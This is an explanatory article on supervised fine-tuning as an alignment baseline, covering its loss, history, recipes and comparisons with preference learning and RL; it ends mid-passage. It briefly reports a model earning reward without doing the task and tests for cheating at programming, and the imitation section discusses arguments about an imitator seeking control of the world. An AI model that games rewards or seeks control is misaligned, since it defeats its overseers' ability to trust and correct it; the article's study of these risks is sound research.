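# Supervised Fine-Tuning on Teacher Responses: An Alignment Baseline and Its Limits

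## What supervised fine-tuning on teacher responses is and where it sits in alignment training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response worth imitating, and train the model to assign such responses a high probability. The person or model that writes the responses is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. SFT is normally the first step in alignment training, in which developers try to make a model behave as they and its users intend. Researchers also use SFT as a baseline for evaluating more elaborate methods.

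The student begins as a base model, a network that has only been pretrained. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits the GPT series with showing that next-token prediction can yield good text generators, and lists SFT among the ways of adapting such a model to particular uses. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions in the same style, because both patterns are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes this problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following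 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### One example, from prompt to weight update

Suppose the teacher answers the prompt "What is the capital of Tanzania?" with "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." The training software joins the two into a chat transcript, marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and feeds it to the student. At every position in the answer, the student outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Tanzania is", it might give 50% to "Dar" (for Dar es Salaam, the largest city and former capital) and 20% to "Dodoma", treating each as one token for simplicity. The less probability the student gives the teacher's token, the larger the loss at that position. The software calculates how a small change in each of the student's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make "Dodoma" more likely. Because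 probabilities must sum to one, the other tokens as a group become less likely by the same amount. The software then repeats the process with the next example.

Only the answer counts towards the loss. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, masks the tokens of the system and user messages so that they contribute nothing to the update. This means that fine-tuning doesn't train the student to write questions. It also doesn't train the student to continue its own writing, because when the student predicts the final word, the words before it are the teacher's, whatever the student would have written. The procedure doesn't check the geography either, so if the teacher had written "Dar es Salaam", the weights would have moved towards that answer just as readily.

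### Who the teacher can be

In the simplest case, people write the answers, which is slow and expensive. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, judges that model-written text has largely replaced human-written text in SFT data, because at scale a strong model writes better than most people. When the teacher is a stronger model, practitioners often call this distillation. The word originally meant only training the student on the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens, which a closed model's customers generally cannot see. SFT needs only the teacher's text. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, made its R1-Distill models this way, by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning that its large R1 model wrote.

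A teacher does not have to be larger than its student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of lab reports, describes several recipes in which the teachers are specialists of the same size as the student. The pipelines for DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra train separate experts, in mathematics or code for example, and then distill them all into a single student. GLM-5's developers use an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as a teacher to restore abilities that later training stages had degraded. These labs mostly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each token, but a specialist or an old checkpoint can also write the responses for SFT.

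Weaker teachers are used mainly in research, where they stand in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. When a stronger student outperforms the weak teacher whose labels it trained on, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

The teacher can also be the same model as the student, given different instructions. In context distillation, developers put instructions before each request, collect the model's responses, and delete the instructions before training. The student trains on the requests alone, paired with those responses, so it learns to act as though the instructions were still there.

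Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, describes a closely related procedure for safety training. A model receives a request, with the company's safety policy in its system prompt, and generates several candidate responses, each with reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards those that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model then rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it reads as general deliberation about safety and no longer recites the policy. The student is trained on the rewritten text without the policy in its prompt, so without the rewrite it would learn to cite a policy it isn't given.

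In nearly all of these cases the responses exist before training starts, so they are off-policy data, meaning text that the current student did not generate. Text generated by a different model is also off-model data.

### What SFT supplies to the later stages

Preference learning, reinforcement learning (RL), or both come after SFT. In preference learning, people or models judge which of two responses is better, and training shifts the student towards the preferred responses. Training can use a reward model that predicts these judgements or learn from them directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RL, the student writes its own responses and training reinforces those that score well, based on a reward model or a test that the answer has to pass. RL therefore needs a student that can already produce some reasonable responses.

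SFT partly teaches format. In the heart-medicine project, the base model did not reliably produce the tags that separate its reasoning from its final answer, so the software that computes rewards could not tell where the answer was. A small amount of SFT fixes this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 began with SFT on only some thousands of examples, which DeepSeek kept few to avoid constraining the style of reasoning that RL would later find. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no SFT stage and still learned to reason, though it mixed languages and was hard to read. The guide therefore somewhat overstates the problem when it says that RL straight from the base model is unstable and ends in mixed languages and repetitive loops.

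For some tasks, fine-tuning before RL has to teach more than format. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one model to pick the relevant columns of a database and then write a query over them. Running the query gives useful feedback only once the model does both steps well enough to produce a correct query occasionally. The researchers therefore had the model, Qwen3-8B, write its own training examples, and before starting RL they fine-tuned it on those whose queries returned the same result as the reference query.

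A higher score after SFT does not guarantee a better starting point for RL. *PriFT* (2026), which proposes a modified SFT loss, found that ordinary SFT produced a weaker model than DFT, another SFT variant, but that the ordinary SFT model then gained substantially from RL, while the DFT model gained less. When Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in Beam's SFT conversations to be more concise, the model's initial score did not change, but it then rose much faster under an identical RL recipe.

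SFT also introduces behaviours that RL can only amplify. Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline factual questions when it did not know the answer, but the model rarely declined, so there was almost nothing to reward. To remedy this, Reflection AI used a small SFT set of about two-thirds abstentions and one-third correct answers. The answers came from an earlier Beam checkpoint because models differ in which facts they know.

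The company also gives a formula for why prevalence matters. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of responses, and its reward sits $g$ standard deviations above that of the alternatives. Its log-odds $L$ then change during RL at roughly

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. With the same reward advantage, a behaviour present in 1% of responses gains log-odds about sixteen times more slowly than one present in 20%, and a behaviour with no advantage stays where SFT left it. After fitting the constant on one run, Reflection AI used the matching equation for rewards to predict gains across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and realised gains.

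In some models, SFT settles much of the model's eventual character. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal Google DeepMind research note of June 2026, describes training the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only the Gemini SFT data. On tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks, the results closely resembled those of the production models. The note warns against extending this finding to other model families. Also, if RL-trained models wrote part of the SFT data, as is common now, some of the influence of RL came through that data.

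*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests why later stages may change so little. In that study, SFT gave the models value-laden stances that persisted, and widely used preference datasets hardly changed them because the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. Training on preference data built with a wider gap did override those stances. Other models changed after SFT without specially built data. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* traces Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, mostly because it refused less often. Beam's safety-trained version refused harmful requests 8.3% more often after RL than after SFT, in relative terms, and complied with harmless ones 10.5% less. How much a model changes after SFT depends on how strongly the later data and rewards favor different behavior.

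### A short history

Training by imitation is older than language models. In robotics, behaviour cloning means recording what an expert does in each situation and training a network to predict the action. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system learned to steer a van this way by copying a human driver. SFT applies the same idea to text, with tokens as the actions. In 2016, Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation, which uses a model as the teacher. As Lambert describes it, the teacher generates one high-probability output for each input, and the student trains on that text as if it were ordinary data.

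InstructGPT used SFT as the first stage of a longer pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 training prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them for 16 passes through the data. Loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after one pass, but Ouyang and colleagues kept training because further passes improved both human ratings and scores from the reward model used later in the pipeline. This was an early sign that users can prefer a model that matches the demonstrations less closely. The contractors then ranked model outputs, a reward model was trained to predict the rankings, and RL trained the SFT model to score well on the reward model. The reward model was also initialized from the SFT model, and a penalty during RL kept the model being trained from drifting too far from its SFT version.

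A year later, academics showed how little the first stage could cost when a model wrote the examples. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written examples and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the result in three hours, for less than $100. In a blind comparison with its teacher, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the two were equal, because the judges were five of the student authors and the comparison covered only single-turn requests. The team noted that Alpaca made up facts frequently, even compared with its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. Within weeks, another group of university researchers released Vicuna, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA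 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

### Current recipes

Those projects relied almost entirely on SFT. In 2026, SFT is usually a short phase before a longer RL phase, and it may be repeated. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the DeepSeek-R1 recipe as a loop: SFT on curated reasoning, then RL, then SFT on the best outputs of the RL-trained model, then RL again. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, likewise uses SFT to establish how the model responds and RL to improve its ability in individual domains.

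A lot of engineering now goes into the short SFT phase. For Beam, for example, Reflection AI trained two experts from the same checkpoint, one for agentic work such as programming and one for alignment. Each went through SFT and then RL. To get SFT data for the agentic expert, the company had an earlier version of the model attempt a subset of the tasks intended for RL, then kept the attempts that passed filters for correctness and quality.

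The alignment expert's training responses came from several teachers. Older Beam checkpoints often wrote the responses where the model's own knowledge mattered. An outside open-weight model wrote several answers to each question about long documents, and the company kept the best one if it cleared a threshold. About 58% of the examples had also been used to train the agentic expert, and another 15% were extended conversations. Only 1.6% were safety examples, and 0.5% were about the model's identity.

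To merge the experts, Reflection AI again began with SFT, using both experts' data and new responses sampled from the experts. This did not recover the performance of both experts, so the company used on-policy distillation to close the gap.

### Why SFT is the baseline, and what to ask of it

SFT is cheap, as Alpaca's low cost shows, and simple to run. The data stays fixed, the loss is the same as in pretraining, and the teacher only has to supply text. There is no reward model to train or exploit. Ouyang and colleagues found that training their largest reward models could be unstable and used a much smaller one instead. Reflection AI had to keep revising its judge's instructions during RL as Beam found new ways to earn reward without doing the task. A method that adds a reward model or judge should outperform plain imitation by enough to justify the addition. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly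 scored their models by how often people preferred the outputs to those of their largest SFT model, and the *PriFT* experiments also use standard SFT as the baseline to improve on.

Arguments over whether the baseline is good enough tend to conflate three questions, which are whether the student can exceed its teacher, whether it can match its teacher, and whether it keeps its existing abilities. ACE-SQL discarded every query that returned the wrong result, so its student trained on better work than its teacher produced on average. A student may therefore be able to exceed its teacher even though its target is the teacher's text. Beam's SFT-only student did not match both of its experts, although they were the same size as the student and had generated some of its training text. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, fine-tuned a model on material from a new domain and then had to use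 the model's earlier checkpoint as a teacher to restore behaviour that the fine-tuning had erased.

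## The training loss and why its target is the teacher

In the Tanzania example, the student gave the teacher's token, "Dodoma", a probability of 20%. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If the student had given it 90%, the loss would have been 0.11. The SFT loss averages this quantity over everything the teacher writes. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the student does. Then

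$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ln q(y\mid x)\big].$$

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$-\ln q(y\mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the teacher's text before token $t$.

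### Why only a copy of the teacher reaches the minimum

For a single prompt, adding and subtracting $\ln p(y)$ splits the loss in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{teacher's entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{forward KL } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The entropy measures how varied the teacher's responses are, and training the student can't change it. The forward KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, averaged over the teacher's text. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The lowest possible loss is therefore the teacher's entropy, and only an exact copy of the teacher reaches it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, use this fact to replace an RL objective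 with SFT. They sample responses from the distribution that is optimal under that objective and fine-tune on them.

The "teacher" in this formula is whatever process produced the data. If thirty contractors write carefully and ten carelessly, and all forty write the same number of responses, a model that exactly minimises the loss answers carelessly a quarter of the time. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) applies the same reasoning to pretraining, where the teacher is an implicit distribution behind internet text.

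*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) analyses a student that learns from a finite dataset and keeps a separate table of probabilities for every input. Its loss is lowest when it copies the frequencies in the data, so with one response per prompt it would memorise that response. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts and can learn patterns that carry over to new ones. But repeated passes over a small dataset still push it towards memorising, as the overfitting in InstructGPT's SFT stage showed.

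### Hard and soft labels

A hard label is the single token that the teacher wrote. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities for that position, for example 90% for "Dodoma", 8% for "Dar" and the remaining 2% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Ordinary SFT uses hard labels, which are the only kind available for human-written text.

Both kinds lead to the same target. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* that the hard-label loss is an unbiased estimate of the teacher–student cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL only by the teacher's entropy. Over enough samples, "Dar" would appear in 8% of the data, and the student would learn its probability from that frequency.

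Soft labels let the student match the teacher with less data. For the tabular student, with $|S|$ inputs, $|A|$ possible labels and $n$ samples, Zhao and Zhu prove that the best achievable distance from the teacher shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{|S||A|/n}$ with hard labels and $|S|/n$ with soft ones. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data with hard labels but only twice the data with soft labels, and the soft-label rate doesn't depend on the number of possible labels. These exact rates don't transfer to language models, which generalise between inputs as a table does not, but a soft label still contains more information than a hard one.

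Some commercial interfaces have provided the probability of each token the model wrote, but not of the alternatives. Zhao and Zhu show that these probabilities can also speed up learning. But the obvious method, weighting each token's loss by the teacher's probability for it, makes the student converge on the teacher's probabilities squared and rescaled, which exaggerates the probability of tokens to which the teacher already gave high probability.

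### The ceiling on reward

Suppose every response has a reward $r(y)$ between 0 and $R$, and a model's score $J$ is its expected reward. The gap between teacher and student on a prompt is

$$J(p)-J(q)=\sum_y \big(p(y)-q(y)\big)\,r(y)\;\le\; R\!\!\sum_{y:\,p(y)>q(y)}\!\!\big(p(y)-q(y)\big)\;=\;R\cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

The inequality holds because responses that the student gives more often than the teacher can only reduce the sum, and no other response scores more than $R$. The final sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of responses. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the same limit in the other direction. A student close to its teacher therefore can't score much worse or much better than the teacher, and a student that imitates perfectly copies the teacher's errors and gets exactly the same score.

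Pinsker's inequality connects this to the training loss by bounding total variation by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If the forward KL over whole responses is 0.02, the total variation is at most 0.1, and the student's score is within $0.1R$ of the teacher's. Tomihari and Sato use the same two steps to bound how much of a teacher's advantage a student can lose.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls a bound based on total variation trivial and proves tighter ones for students trained with this loss. These bounds also measure the student's shortfall against the teacher, and they don't require the teacher to be good.

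A small example shows how the loss and the reward can conflict. A prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 1, 0.6 and 0, and the teacher gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The teacher's expected reward is $0.7\times1+0.2\times0.6+0.1\times0=0.82$.

| Model | Probabilities of the three responses | SFT loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, or perfect imitator | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
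| Imperfect imitator | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Model that nearly always gives the best response | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Reward maximiser | 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 1 |

The imperfect imitator gives the worthless response twice as often as the teacher does, but its loss is far lower than that of the model scoring 0.99. The reward maximiser has an infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to responses that the teacher writes 30% of the time. Further SFT on the same teacher's data cannot raise a perfect imitator's score from 0.82 towards 1.

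The ceiling assumes that the data is an unfiltered sample of what the teacher writes. If developers discard the worthless responses, the target becomes a better teacher that scores 0.91. The ceiling also assumes that users sample from the student at temperature 1, meaning in proportion to its probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely response, which here is also the best. To match the teacher exactly, the student needs enough data and capacity to represent the teacher's distribution.

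An experiment by Tomihari and Sato shows a student approaching the limit set by its teacher. The teacher was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, run with a slow sampling procedure that strongly favours whole responses to which the model assigns high probability. The student was the same model with ordinary sampling, fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. On 500 other problems, the teacher scored 71.4%, the student 64.3%, and the model before fine-tuning 50.8%, so training closed about two-thirds of the gap. Sampling the student at a temperature of 0.25 raised its score to 72.2%, about the same as the teacher's.

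### What a student does when it can't match the teacher

A student smaller than its teacher may be unable to represent the teacher's distribution. Suppose the teacher correctly gives one minor poet's birth year as 1861 and another's as 1874, but the student can't distinguish the two poets and so has to give the same probabilities for both. If the questions are equally common, the student's loss is lowest when it gives each year 50%. It then answers fluently but is wrong half the time. If it always gave the same year, it would be right just as often, but its loss would be infinite because the teacher sometimes gives the other year. Answers that admit ignorance would also raise the loss, since the teacher never wrote any.

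Researchers call this behaviour mode-covering, because the student spreads probability over everything the teacher says. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that it can leave a student of limited capacity with an overly diffuse distribution. Zucchet and Linderman make the effect exact. Averaged over the training data, a student whose loss has reached a minimum satisfies

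$$H(q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The student's entropy exceeds its teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains after training. For the two poets, the teacher's entropy is zero, and the student's entropy and the remaining divergence are both $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The proof uses the model's last layer, which produces a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 makes the predictions more confident, and a number slightly below 1 makes them less confident. When the loss is at a minimum, neither change can reduce it, so the average score of the teacher's tokens must equal the average score of tokens drawn from the student's own predictions. The student's loss on the teacher's text then equals the student's entropy, and the identity follows from the decomposition of the loss. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed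 the match between loss and entropy in both pretraining and SFT.

The identity compares the student with the teacher, so it doesn't mean that SFT always makes a model's output more varied. A student that starts much less certain than its teacher will become more certain during training. Real training runs may also stop well before a minimum, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that simple descriptions such as "mode-covering" need qualifying when the training budget is finite. When the student is already close to the teacher, the forward KL and the reverse KL, which averages over the student's text, push the weights in nearly the same direction.

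### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not depend on rewards. In the three-response example, if the response the teacher gives 70% of the time were worthless and the one it gives 10% of the time were the best, the teacher's score would fall from 0.82 to 0.22, but every loss in the table would stay the same. Training to maximise likelihood pushes a model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one reason to train on human preferences.

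They also objected that the loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. The loss at a token depends on the probability the student gave it, which is a poor guide to how much the token matters. If the teacher writes "commence" and the student gave that word 2%, the loss is 3.9. If the teacher writes a minus sign in an equation and the student gave it 60%, the loss is only 0.5, even though a student with a 40% chance of getting the sign wrong will often ruin the calculation. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) puts this in RL terms, saying that SFT gives every token from the teacher the same positive credit.

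Wang and colleagues build a theory on this difference between tokens, calling positions where the next token must be exact "bridges" and positions where several choices would do "gardens". Across seven teacher–student pairs, they found that training on a mixture of hard and soft labels gave better results on reasoning and coding tests than soft labels alone, even though the student's probabilities on the teacher's text were further from the teacher's. They argue that hard labels concentrate probability on one token, which helps at bridges, while soft labels preserve variety in gardens. Even if that explanation is incomplete, the result shows that matching the teacher's probabilities more closely on its text does not guarantee a better student.

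### Imitating people: a limit and a safeguard

Alignment researchers were debating the ceiling before chat assistants existed. In *How common is imitation?*, Paul Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine learning systems, since object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. In *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, he considered an AI "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a simple way. He suggested that if people aren't good enough at the task, the AI could imitate a person helped by other AI systems.

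Christiano thought the greater difficulty was that an AI may be superhuman in some respects and still unable to copy a person exactly. He imagined a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way that looks just like the human's failures. Under many definitions of imitation, the robot imitates best by failing every time. Its owner wants it to stack the blocks even if that takes ten seconds, but the human never demonstrates a slow success.

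Christiano wrote that constant failure minimises the KL divergence, which is true of the reverse KL. The forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never produce the fast success that the human usually does. But if the robot could stack quickly even 1% of the time, the SFT loss would be lowest if it did so and failed the other 99% of the time. The human never stacks slowly, so giving that any probability would only raise the loss. A language model can output any token, so its limits come from capacity and data, but the problem can be similar. For the student that confuses two poets, saying "I'm not sure" is like stacking slowly, because it is better than a wrong answer but is not what the teacher would say.

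In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed that the teacher should adapt to the student. A human performs the task while trying to pass for the AI, the AI tries to pass for the human, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. The AI would learn to do a task only if both can do it in a way that looks the same to the evaluator. For example, if the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI would not learn to move.

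Later work mostly treated the ceiling as a reason to pursue other methods. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) judged imitation unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. It acknowledged that imitators can benefit from being faster and more consistent than humans, and that they might be useful as research assistants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise saw no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the ability of the people imitated.

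The best-known early evidence that models copy human errors came from pretrained models. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely under the model's training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

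The low scores were partly by design, because the researchers had dropped some draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The effect of model size is better evidence. Larger models did better on questions that had the same wording pattern but didn't involve misconceptions, which suggests that they were copying a flawed source more accurately. These results are for 2021 models, which learned mainly from the web. Lin and colleagues added an appendix with other teams' results for newer models, which already did better. SFT also trains a model to copy misconceptions whenever the teacher's responses contain them.

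The ceiling also limits harm. If the "reward" in the earlier inequality is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the student's probability of giving a harmful response is at most the teacher's plus the total variation distance between them. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make an informal argument of this kind about extreme risks in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of a person, so training an advanced imitator to be more accurate makes that outcome less likely.

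One objection to imitation, raised in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, is that the simplest way to reproduce human decisions may be to reproduce the planning behind them, which could give the model a planning process of its own. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises another objection. Predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, and a part of the model that makes those choices might seek control over the world to help it predict accurately. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices would never have had a visible effect outside the computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they have no such effect, so it would have no reason to seek control. This reply depends on a judgement about which theory would be simpler for a trained network, and no experiment has settled that.

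The mathematical guarantee is also weak against behaviour the teacher never shows, where the stakes are highest. The forward KL heavily penalises a student for leaving out something the teacher does, but barely penalises it for adding something the teacher never does. A student that does something unprecedented once in a thousand responses, but otherwise copies the teacher perfectly, has a loss only 0.001 above the minimum. Unlike standard SFT, the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) has a mechanism for dealing with this. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human what to do. The paper proves that these requests rapidly become rarer.

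The safeguard also depends on who the teacher is and what happens after SFT. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about imitating people, but models now write most SFT data. RL then moves the student away from imitation, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the SFT model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a penalty may fail to keep behaviour safe when the reference model has only learned to predict what a trusted person would do.

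## How the baseline compares with preference learning and reinforcement learning

Stiennon and colleagues presented their objections to the SFT loss alongside an experiment. They collected about 123,000 Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to reproduce those summaries. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team trained a reward model on about 65,000 of these comparisons. Finally, the team ran RL against that reward model, a step later used for InstructGPT too.

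Labellers preferred a 13-billion-parameter SFT model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 43% of the time, compared with 61% for an RL model a tenth of that size. A perfect imitator of the users would win about half of these comparisons, so the large SFT model did worse than its teachers, while the small RL model did better. Some of the difference arose because the RL models wrote longer summaries. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. After correcting for length, labellers would still prefer the 6.7-billion-parameter RL model's summaries to the users' an estimated 65% of the time.

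The labellers who compared summaries also took more care than the Reddit users who wrote the example summaries. The Reddit users were writing for a forum, while the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions and dismissed the least accurate. The labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that a fair test would have required similar time spent on writing good demonstrations, which they could not do. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning from comparisons and how much came from better human data.

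InstructGPT came closer to a fair test, because one team of contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also reported win rates of 85% and 71% against GPT-3 without fine-tuning, but these don't measure what RL adds to SFT. Contractors who supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who did.

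Even in this comparison, the RL model was trained on more data. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts but ranked outputs for 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. RL then used another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Training the largest RL model also took about twelve times as much computation as training the largest SFT model, although both took far less than pretraining.

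### Why judging can be easier than writing

In the earlier three-response example, the teacher gives the best response 70% of the time and scores 0.82 on average. If the same teacher can always recognise the best response, a student trained on its judgements could approach a score of 1. A teacher's judgements can therefore set a higher target for the student than the teacher's own responses do.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a maze. Checking a proposed route only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing a route from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn at every position.

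People also have practical reasons to write worse answers than they would pick in a comparison. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) suggests that contractors may lack the knowledge or incentive to write a detailed answer to every question, yet prefer detailed answers when they see them. This would help explain why training on human preferences improved on training on human demonstrations.

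Comparisons also give the student information about mistakes that no teacher would demonstrate. A summary that swaps the roles of two people may share nearly every word with a correct one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model scored the correct version higher in 97% of such pairs. For pairs of summaries from their RL models, the reward model predicted which one people preferred 62% of the time, while the probability that an SFT model assigned to each summary was no better than chance.

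But a reward model only approximates its judges' preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues used RL to optimize more strongly for an early reward model's scores, people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

Judging answers may not be easier for a language model than writing them. The model can write a detailed answer to every question, and comparing two answers may take more computation than writing one, because the model has to read both. Sharma and colleagues therefore questioned whether replacing human judges with models was the best use of those models.

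### When the teacher is as strong as the critic

Preference learning from a model's judgements is called learning from AI feedback, and the judging model is called the critic. In 2023, several open models improved markedly after this step. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the SFT data for such models often came from GPT-3.5, while the judgements came from the stronger GPT-4. The gain might have come from access to GPT-4 rather than from preference learning.

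The researchers took single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. ShareGPT's answers came from GPT-3.5, and the researchers also had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. For the AI-feedback pipeline, they first fine-tuned a base model on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. On the remaining 90%, GPT-4 or Claude chose between the teacher's answer and one from the fine-tuned student, and the researchers used DPO to train the student on these choices. They trained the SFT-only models on a teacher's answers to all the prompts. In a test with Llama 7B, most of the benefit of SFT came from the first part of the data, so the 10% share still gave the pipeline a strong start.

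The researchers evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. The critic from training also served as the judge, which should have favoured models trained on its preferences.

After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, AI feedback could add more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less with GPT-4 as critic. But for every base model, SFT alone on the critic's own answers matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by feedback, whether the critic was GPT-4 or Claude. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, SFT followed by feedback improved little, if at all, on SFT using all the prompts.

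Using the critic as the judge may have helped SFT too. A student that copies GPT-4's answers also picks up its style, and GPT-4 may favour that style when judging. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 scores the models, but weaker evidence of which model people would find more useful.

The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% after training on preference data that included its own answers, and 68.5% with data made from Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. Swapping the data changed each model's score by only 2.6 points, which suggests that poor samples were not the main reason for Llama's small gain.

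### The hundred-action example

Sharma and colleagues offered a possible explanation in the form of a bandit problem, in which a model makes one choice and receives a reward. There are 100 possible actions, ordered by reward. The teacher's choices centre on about the 80th percentile and the student's on about the 40th. SFT trains on 500,000 actions sampled from the teacher. For AI feedback, the student supplies 500,000 pairs of actions, the true reward decides which action in each pair wins, and a reward model learns from the results. The new probabilities are then

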